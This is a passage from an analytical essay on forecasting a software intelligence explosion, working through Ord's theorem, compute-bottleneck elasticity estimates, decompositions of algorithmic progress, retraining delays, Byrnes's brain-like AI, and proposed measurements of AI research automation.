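| 12, 6, 4, 3, … (12 divided by n) | 35 | 90 | no limit |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … (halving each time) | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the middle row, no gain per generation, however large, leads to infinity at a finite date. In the bottom row, even gains that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would do so, because their sum grows without limit.

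Ord's result holds even if laboratories don't wait for one generation of AI to finish before starting the next. He also considers a continuous model in which the pace of progress depends on the AI that existed some fixed time ago, say a month. Growth during any month then depends only on abilities that AI had already reached, which are finite, so ability can't become infinite in that month or any later one.

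Growth can be extremely fast without ever reaching infinity. Ord's example is

dA/dt = A log A.

The growth rate here is log A, which keeps rising as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. To find out whether it reaches infinity, one adds up the time each small gain takes. For an equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), the total is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity, and A reaches infinity in finite time only if this integral is finite. For A<sup>2</sup>, starting from 1, it equals 1. For A log A, the time needed to reach a level A is log(log A) plus a constant, which grows very slowly but has no limit. The solution is

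A(t) = A<sub>0</sub> raised to the power e<sup>t</sup>.

If A starts at 10, it is about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10<sup>20</sup> after three. Ord thinks this equation could describe AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as their number grows, because they benefit from one another's work. In continuous models, growth that outruns every exponential but never becomes infinite occurs only in a narrow range of cases. Once generations take time, however, Ord expects it by default if each gain grows fast enough.

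Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software around it, but they change only a small part of what makes the AI a good researcher. Designing a better main training process takes months, and replacing today's chip-printing technology could take decades. He therefore expects growth to accelerate while AI shortens these delays, settle into a new, faster exponential once AI can't shorten them further, and eventually level off.

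Ord's theorem is a reason to distrust forecasts of literal infinity. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy that fully automates software research and automates 5% of research in other sectors. The simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. Under the theorem, that can't literally happen unless the time for each trip around the loop shrinks towards zero.

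The theorem is much less reassuring about speed. If the shortest possible generation takes a month and each one doubles efficiency, software becomes 4,096 times as efficient in a year. Forecasters don't need a theory of intelligence to estimate the minimum generation time, but they do need to know how AI systems improve, for instance whether a useful gain requires months of new training or only a change to the surrounding software. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

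### Why computing power could cap the speed-up

An AI researcher with an idea for a better algorithm usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. Better software can supply more researchers, but it can't supply more chips. Economists often describe this kind of shortage with a constant-elasticity formula, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also uses to combine research tasks:

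Y = [αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>.

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and α is the weight on computing power. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1, and a fixed amount of either input limits how far adding more of the other can raise Y.

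Suppose K and L both equal 1 today, the two have equal weights, and ρ is −0.2. With computing power fixed, the formula becomes

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 L<sup>−0.2</sup>]<sup>−5</sup>.

As labour increases, L<sup>−0.2</sup> shrinks towards zero, which leaves 0.5 in the brackets. Raising 0.5 to the power −5 gives 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. So even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could make progress only 32 times as fast. The table gives the speed-up for other values, with equal weights and fixed computing power.

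| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Tom Davidson sets out this argument and tries to answer it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between 2 and 100 times. Researchers at Epoch AI had used −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing. That value gives a cap of about 6 times, and progress would soon slow as ideas got harder to find.

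Davidson doubts that a figure from factories applies to AI research. The studies typically cover cases in which labour per unit of capital varied about twofold, while an explosion would increase it many thousandfold. In the table, ten times the labour gives speed-ups of 3.2 if ρ is 0 and 2.4 if ρ is −0.4, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. With 100,000 times the labour, the speed-ups are 316 and 5.5. Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise their work around whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs might do this in days or weeks.

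### The abacus objection

Critics of the formula point out that it treats both inputs alike. Suppose an AI company had today's staff but only an abacus for its experiments. Using the formula with equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, its economists would conclude that even today's best chips could make progress at most six times as fast, which is absurd.

Davidson replied that equal weights make sense only if neither input is much scarcer than the other. He thinks this is roughly true today, since AI companies pay very high salaries for top researchers and those researchers keep asking for more chips. At the abacus company, another researcher would be almost worthless and another computer extremely valuable, so equal weights would be wrong. This answers the example as stated, but it also shows that the cap of 32 depends on a judgement about present conditions as well as on ρ.

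The historical version of the objection is harder to answer. One critic estimates that computing power for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour grew perhaps a few thousandfold. If ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs are balanced now, the formula implies that doubling the number of researchers at the start of that period would have sped up progress by only about 1%. That is hard to believe, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the inputs had become balanced just as people began to ask about an intelligence explosion. Davidson accepted that this counts against the simple formula.

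But a useful experiment may need far more computing power than it once did, because laboratories have been training much larger models. It may therefore be better to define K as the number of experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, rather than as computing power. Defined this way, K has changed much less over the years, and the historical objection is much weaker.

### Two answers from four companies

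Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried both versions on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how computing power per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. If a company can easily replace people with chips, it should buy many more chips per employee when chips become relatively cheaper.

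One study estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 when it counted computing power, which means that chips and researchers replace each other easily. When it counted experiments near the size of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the study's model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

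The same data can lead to both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computing power falls to a tenth, and the largest training runs become 100 times as big. A company responds by buying 100 times as much computing power per employee. Its use has risen a hundredfold after a tenfold fall in price, so the elasticity measured in computing power is 2. But an experiment at 1% of the size of the largest run now needs 100 times the computing power and costs ten times as much. The company runs as many of these experiments per employee as before, despite the higher price, so the elasticity measured in experiments is 0.

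The forecast depends heavily on this choice. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires only the usual condition, that a growing workforce outpaces the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If the elasticity is below 1, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed staff of humans could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

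Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power each company used to train its models. They based this ratio on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption especially weakens the estimate that counts experiments, because it fixes their number in advance. Once the calculation also adjusts for training computing power, only differences in staff numbers are left to explain. The staff figures include people who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

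The higher estimate, 2.58, also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as similar in every check they ran, but when they calculated that price differently, the estimate fell to 0.89. This is below the threshold of 1, though too close to it to rule out either answer.

### Better researchers and cheaper experiments

Both calculations assume that all researchers are equally good, and the strongest objections to a cap are based on differences in ability. A better researcher may need fewer experiments to make the same progress. Suppose one idea in 50 works for an average researcher and one in 10 for an excellent one. With the same chips, the excellent researcher makes five times as many discoveries. Forethought adds that able AI researchers could test ideas in smaller models, design more informative experiments and stop unpromising ones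 early.

The analysis cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. If ρ were −0.4, that speedup would slightly exceed what an unlimited number of researchers could achieve. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they show that a cap on the benefit of more workers may not apply to better workers.

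Critics of the cap make a similar point by imagining a company whose staff think at a tenth of the speed of OpenAI's and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. This company would presumably make much slower progress. It would be surprising if making researchers faster and better helped up to the present human level but hardly at all beyond it. Defenders of the cap can reply that the slow company would have more chips than its staff could use, whereas real companies are already short of chips.

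Better judgement also has limits, however. A researcher whose ideas work one time in ten can make at most ten times as many discoveries by choosing perfectly. Any further gain has to come from experiments that use fewer resources or from bigger discoveries.

Experiments do need less computing power as algorithms improve. When software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and also train twice as many models of a given ability. If K and L both double, the formula gives twice the pace whatever the value of ρ, so the cap disappears. But this works only if researchers can keep learning from models of the same ability. If every useful experiment has to be, for example, 1% of the size of the largest training run, better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments, which depends only on how the laboratory divides its chips.

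Davidson argues that experiments of this size can't be so important. He thinks that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the number of such experiments has fallen, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed. This is some evidence for his view, but individual companies may have spent more to keep running as many large experiments as before.

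Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and says that the exact value within this range makes little difference early in an explosion. That is true with ten times the labour, but with a thousand times the labour, the formula gives a speed-up of 10 at ρ = −0.2 and 32 at ρ = 0. Allowing for a shortage of computing power, he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training computing power within a year, without new hardware.

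### An experiment that could separate the limits

Company records are unlikely to settle the question, because companies increased their staff, their chips and the size of their models at the same time. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials instead. AI agents make such trials much easier, since an experimenter can change the number of agents without hiring anyone.

A useful trial would give groups of agents the same research problem and the same number of days, and would vary the number of agents and their computing power for experiments separately. The groups would have to differ greatly in size. With equal weights, ten times the labour can hardly distinguish a ρ of 0 from one of −0.4, while a thousand times the labour should speed up research about 32 times if ρ is 0 and about 5 times if it is −0.4.

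A small speed-up could still be due to poor coordination among the thousand agents rather than a shortage of computing power. The experimenters could test this by giving the large group more computing power for its experiments. If the extra agents then became useful, computing power was the limit. If they didn't, the experimenters could improve the coordination tools, as Trammell suggests, or use faster chips to shorten each experiment. They should also repeat the trial with a more capable model and the same computing power, to see whether better researchers need fewer experiments.

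Researchers would have to record the cost of the agents' thinking separately from the cost of their experiments. METR (2026) identifies this as one of the difficulties in measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. METR has begun measuring this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour, which provides a human baseline for the agents' results.

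NanoGPT is convenient because its experiments need little computing power, but this is also its main weakness as a test. Small experiments may be enough to improve small models but not the largest ones. The experimenters would therefore have to try a sample of the agents' ideas in much larger models, including some that the agents had rejected because they didn't help small ones.

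## What knowledge of algorithms and training adds to a forecast

Some algorithms help large AI models far more than small ones. A forecaster can't discover this by counting researchers or chips, because it depends on how the algorithms work. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008 about how much such details matter. Yudkowsky thought intelligence came mainly from a few deep insights into the design of minds, while Hanson thought it came mainly from accumulating knowledge and useful detail.

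### Architecture against content

Their test case was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Its staff wrote common knowledge by hand in a formal language so that a program could reason with it. Lenat had earlier built EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and that Lenat had wasted his time on Cyc ever since.

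In a post called "I Heart CYC", Hanson defended Lenat's view as reasonable. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He thought a program that knew enough could read and learn for itself, but until then people would have to type the knowledge in.

Yudkowsky compared such projects to building a calculator by storing sums. A machine that has stored "7 + 6 = 13" and thousands of similar facts still fails on new sums because it has no procedure for adding, but its builders conclude that it needs more facts.

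The dispute over whether capability comes mainly from content or from design affects forecasts of whether a small project could get far ahead. Such a project can't quickly gather as much content as the rest of the world, but if design matters more, one insight might be enough.

Hanson still held his view in *The Age of Em*, where he gave fifteen reasons to doubt that one small team could set off an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser (2016) reprints the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson wrote that in sixty years of AI research, high-level architecture had "only mattered modestly for system performance", that proposals for new architectures were increasingly rare, and that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. A reader complained that Hanson stated his claims much more strongly than his sources justified, and Muehlhauser agreed.

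Google researchers published the transformer the following year. Language models built on it start from random numbers and learn by predicting text, so Lenat was wrong that people would first have to type in a large body of knowledge. But he and Hanson were right that an AI needs a great deal of content, since the models became useful only after training on an enormous amount of human writing.

Yudkowsky was right that a single general design could learn very different skills. In 2017 he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. In three days it surpassed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Hanson replied that a simple design's success at one narrow game is weak evidence of how many parts a general mind needs. Language models weaken that reply, since one basic design now handles translation,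 programming and mathematics.

But Yudkowsky also thought that a small team might build a powerful AI unnoticed. So far, progress has taken large companies, huge data centres and thousands of researchers. The evidence supports Yudkowsky on how general one design can be, and Hanson on how easily a small project could pull ahead.

J. Storrs Hall, who criticized treating superintelligence as a black box, made a better forecast than either in some respects. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, he predicted a feedback loop, and he needed no theory of algorithms to do so. Once AI visibly worked, investment and talent would flow into it, as they had into aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in France, and the results would attract still more.

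Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the contributions of training text and model design more directly. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gain came from the text.

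This supports Hanson, but only for those years and for small models. Patel and Han think careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost everything. They also argue that better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a comparison of small models can't show. They started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the most important design change of the past fifteen years.

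### Taking "algorithmic progress" apart

Growth models usually represent better text, designs and training methods by a single number, the growth rate of efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used the results of hundreds of language models to estimate that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

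Researchers began with a small modern transformer and replaced individual parts with older versions. Each time, they measured how much more computing power the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer parts saved less than half the computing power. The gains overlapped, so multiplying them together suggested that the modern design was 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network used for language before the transformer, but the measured figure was 7.9. Even with generous estimates for untested inventions, such as better training text, the total came to about 76, nearly 300 times less than the estimated 22,000.

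Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the difference by the size of training runs. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Above a minimum that no model can beat, loss usually falls as a power of the computing power C used for training:

loss above the minimum = k C<sup>−a</sup>.

A larger exponent a means the model gains more from additional computing power. Suppose a is 0.08 for an old design and 0.10 for a new one, and the two perform equally well when C is 1. To match the new design at any larger C, the old one needs C<sup>1.25</sup>, so the new design is C<sup>0.25</sup> times as efficient. That is 10 times when C is 10,000 and 100 times when C is 100 million. The advantage grows with C even if nobody improves the new design further.

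To see whether real designs behave this way, they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTMs at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2023 gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
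|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The second row reflects a correction to earlier advice. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended using extra computing power mostly to train larger models. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. The mistake did little harm in small training runs but more in large ones.

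Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns used an earlier version of these results, which put the total gain at 6,930 times. The revision halves the total but leaves the gain from scale-independent changes at 2.6 times, which is the figure he needed for a fixed stock of chips.

The figures for 2023 are uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. But when they made the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

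Ho and colleagues had also looked for changes in the exponents and found that they hardly mattered. I expect controlled experiments to be more reliable on this question, but nobody has run them at the scale where most of the supposed gain occurs.

The choice of comparison can also create the appearance of progress, even when nobody invents anything new. In a series of transformers that all use mixture of experts, each trained with more computing power than the last, efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but the models remain about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout.

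### Why scale matters when the chips are fixed

That 63% depends on training runs that keep getting larger. Computing power for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, which has made old inventions increasingly valuable. With a fixed stock of chips, this source of progress largely disappears, so a forecaster who extrapolates past efficiency gains would overestimate future ones.

However, a fixed stock of chips can still be large. If everyone had still been using LSTMs in 2023 and someone had then discovered the early transformer, the table implies a 352-fold gain as soon as a company trained a large model with it. Automated researchers in a large data centre could make similar discoveries. Companies that expected to have more chips every year had good reason to favour algorithms that work best at scale, so automated researchers with a fixed stock might look for different ones. The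 results of Gundlach and colleagues are therefore good evidence against extending the trend, but they don't show that future discoveries will be small.

Davidson suggests a way for companies to correct their estimates of how much their algorithms have improved. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and a better one with three times as many in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the new model, so the company concludes that its algorithms have become 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, it should also train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 times as many operations to match that model, the efficiency gain is 2.5 times.

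Davidson expects the real correction to be small, but even in his example it removes about a quarter of the growth rate. That would reduce estimated returns of 1.2 to about 0.9, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

### Anthropic's account of its models

Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities and describes a company whose models improved without enormous training runs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error.

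If models improve greatly while training runs stay the same size, new algorithms or better data must be responsible, which would strengthen the case for a software intelligence explosion. But an upper limit doesn't show how much the runs grew. They could have grown almost tenfold, from 10<sup>25</sup> operations to just under 10<sup>26</sup>, and stayed below the limit. A reply to backslashN adds that "most" doesn't rule out that Anthropic's strongest models used more.

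Companies also use chips for more than training runs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says computing power is still an important basis for AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But he expects progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Gundlach and colleagues studied only pretraining and stopped at 2023. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss. On a scale of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, so a forecaster who tracked only pretraining would have missed it.

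### Does retraining slow the loop?

Reinforcement learning can improve a model that already exists, but a new architecture usually requires training a new one. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the training time for a leading model at about three months. The growth equation does not include this delay.

Forethought starts with a rough estimate that software efficiency must double five times before the pace of research doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a laboratory must also halve its training time. It can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of training a better one. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Each doubling of efficiency takes 0.89 times as long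 as the last, compared with 0.87 without retraining.

Retraining has a much larger effect if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If the pace of research doubled each time efficiency doubled, each doubling would take half as long as the last without retraining, and 0.71 times as long with it.

Forethought also simulated a laboratory that automates its research suddenly, before it has had time to shorten its training runs. The table shows how many months pass before the model's equations reach infinity.

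| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | Retraining, first run takes 30 days | Retraining, first run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long here, rather than 20% longer. The simple calculation assumes that training runs have already become shorter by the time AI does all the research. How much retraining slows the process therefore depends partly on how suddenly the research is automated.

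Even the simulation may be too optimistic about new architectures. It divides the chips between research and continuous training, and assumes that the model keeps everything it has already learned. That is reasonable for a better training method, but a laboratory can't simply continue training an LSTM as a transformer. The 20% estimate also assumes that a laboratory can finish training faster by splitting it among enough chips. As Trammell points out, some computations must happen in sequence, which limits how much time this can save.

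The simulation leaves out improvements that don't require retraining, such as better tools and cheaper ways to run a model. If most progress comes from these, or from reinforcement learning on an existing model, the delay could be much shorter. The analysis is a good reason to expect retraining to delay an explosion, but not to prevent one.

### Byrnes's brain-like AI

All these estimates concern systems like today's language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects a different kind of AI to overtake them. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units and which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm. The instructions for building the brain have to fit in a small genome, yet people with essentially the same brains invented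 farming, science and computers.

Byrnes argues that language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing. That makes them useful early, but it is unclear how they would get far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to play as well as a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it superhuman takes little more.

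He therefore expects most of the research to happen before a brain-like AI looks impressive. He guesses that getting from that point to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, over at most about two years. By contrast, he says the scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of research over the same range of ability. He also thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level AI, perhaps in a couple of weeks.

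This takeoff wouldn't require AI to improve AI. Byrnes uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the speed of progress equals the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of doing so. Forecasts about language models usually predict fast progress because automated researchers would greatly increase the effort, whereas Byrnes predicts it because he expects the difficulty to be low. He thinks Yudkowsky overemphasized AI research by AI, since an AI good enough to do excellent research would already have passed the critical stage.

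One objection is that someone would have found such a powerful design by now. Byrnes replies that the cortex works, and neuroscientists still don't agree on how. He also points out that people sometimes overlook simple inventions for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases. This comparison is weak, because far more people have tried to build intelligent machines than to improve suitcases.

Critics' stronger objection is that incomplete versions of the design would come first. Developers could make up for the defects in these versions by running them faster or making them larger, and could sell whatever was useful. They could also train a brain-like AI on human writing or combine it with a language model. Capabilities would then rise more gradually, and other companies would notice. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would keep an already impressive brain-like AI below superintelligence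 for years, but such an obstacle may be hard to identify before anyone has built the AI.

Critics also doubt that the cortex does anything fundamentally different from a transformer. Several newer designs perform about as well as transformers, which may mean that scale matters more than design. It could also mean that all these designs, transformers included, share a limitation the brain doesn't have.

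The cortex is strong evidence that a very efficient learning algorithm is possible, but we can learn little from it about how much work it would take to get from an impressive version to a superintelligent one. AlphaZero isn't much help with that either, because it could play millions of simulated games with exact rules and a clear winner, while an AI learning to run a company or do science has no such simulator.

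The transformer is a better precedent, but it only partly supports Byrnes's view. It mattered more than all the other design changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined. But its advantage was modest in small models and grew as companies used more chips, while Byrnes expects a new design to achieve far more with far less computing power. In a note from July 2026, he argues that the long series of improvements to language models comes largely from their dependence on data and computing power, so a brain-like AI wouldn't need to repeat it. This argument is consistent with his view, but it doesn't support his estimate of 30 person-years.

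Byrnes also predicted that language models would remain ordinary research tools and never become autonomous researchers. This looks increasingly doubtful, as Cunningham and colleagues report growing evidence that AI systems help to discover better algorithms. If he is wrong, language models could cause an intelligence explosion before anyone builds a brain-like AI, or could design a brain-like AI themselves. He accepts that they might design one, but says this would hardly change his concerns about what follows.

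### The missing rate of discovery

Researchers who know a design well can predict how it will perform with more computing power. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But nobody has a similar way to forecast when someone will discover a better design.

The historical record is too short for a reliable estimate of how often major scale-dependent changes occur. Gundlach and colleagues identify two in eleven years. If such discoveries come at random with a constant average frequency, the 95% confidence interval for that frequency runs from one every 18 months to one every 45 years. Even an exact figure would describe human researchers with a growing supply of chips, and both conditions would change in a software intelligence explosion.

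Knowing what kind of improvement matters can still show which parts of research automation would speed up. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training text came from methods that automated researchers could try out. For example, they could filter the text in a thousand ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best version. A new architecture whose benefits appear only at large scale would be much harder to find this way.

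The same distinction matters for a recent change at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. If larger training runs caused this, the faster decline would end when the supply of chips stopped growing. If automated researchers were finding better algorithms, it could continue on the same chips and even speed up.

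## What measurements inside AI companies show

Outsiders can't tell whether larger training runs or automated researchers made OpenAI's models improve faster, but OpenAI could find out from its own records. Many other differences between growth models are about quantities that AI companies could measure but rarely publish.

Trials that separately varied the number of AI researchers, their ability and their chips could show which of these limits progress. But companies usually increase all three at once, so researchers have to infer how much each contributes.

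Cunningham and colleagues draw a growth model as a diagram in which an arrow runs from each input to whatever it helps produce, and each arrow has an elasticity. As in their simpler model, progress accelerates without extra staff or chips if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. The diagram helps locate bottlenecks. For example, a lack of chips for experiments weakens the arrow from AI capability to better algorithms, and therefore every loop that includes this arrow.

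For the loop that runs from better algorithms to more capable AI and back, they rewrite the condition as a product:

returns to research × research gained from more capable AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

A forecaster can use this formula without a theory of how an AI does research. But the formula's middle quantity depends on whatever makes one AI a better researcher than another, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence about that quantity.

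### A threshold of 15%

They therefore calculated how large the middle quantity would have to be. To measure capability, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which gives returns of 1. Models trained with 2.7 times as much computing power score about 6.5 points higher, and they assumed that algorithms 2.7 times as efficient would have the same effect. The loop then reaches a strength of 1 if each point raises research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

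One estimate of the recent productivity gain per point starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers faster, so the estimate assumes no speedup at that date. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. This gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, which means progress would slow if the numbers of staff and chips stopped growing.

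Both percentages are sensitive to their assumptions. The 15% depends on how quickly algorithms improve, and published estimates range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The table shows what these estimates imply if the other numbers stay the same.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 42% |
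| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining (the value used) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages, from a later analysis | 7% |

In the bottom row, 9% would already be enough, but it is far too little in the top row, which may be the better guide to a laboratory that can't make its training runs any larger.

The 9% could also be too low or too high. It is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think that recent models have added more per point than earlier ones. If the last eight of the 16 points brought the whole fourfold gain, each of those points was worth 19%. But they also think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge such effects. And even if engineers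 are four times as productive, research as a whole may not be. If labour has a third of the weight among research inputs, research becomes only 1.6 times as productive, a gain of 3% per point.

These figures can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on, but they are better evidence that the loop has become stronger since early 2025. As the Lucas critique would suggest, an estimate from before coding agents is a poor guide to what has happened since.

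### What company accounts could add

A company's accounts would provide another estimate of the middle quantity. Research on dividing computing power between training a model and running it implies that one more point of capability is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI workers. If the company spends its money sensibly, the benefit of those workers depends on the share of its research budget spent on running AI. If that share is one half, 30% more workers raise research output by about 15%, which is just enough. With only 15% more workers, running AI would have to take up the entire budget to produce the same gain.

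Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is still low, but no company publishes it. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share was at most 1% at the start but may be substantial now. The estimate also has the familiar weakness of treating a better AI as more copies of an older one.

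Some researchers ask AI companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The spending figures would help outsiders estimate the number and cost of AI workers, while the share of advances would come closer to measuring what AI can do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also proposes tracking how human researchers spend their time, which could reveal the tasks that still hold research back.

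An easier approach would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If either change alone would help little but both together would help a lot, researchers and computing power are poor substitutes for each other.

METR used the NanoGPT contest to test what happens when a laboratory buys more AI labour. The AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on people kept producing results for much longer. This supports the apple-picking model, though only for one small and heavily studied problem.

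### Tasks with answers that a computer can check

The feedback loop needs AI that is good at AI research, but not necessarily at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate this narrow ability from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. If the loops that improve algorithms add up to 1.2, algorithms improve faster and faster. But if each 1% gain in efficiency also weakens the link from efficiency to broad ability by 0.3%, the total for broad ability is 0.9, and progress there slows down.

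This could happen because models learn best by trial and error when a computer can check the result. A computer can easily check whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a research direction was a good choice may take months.

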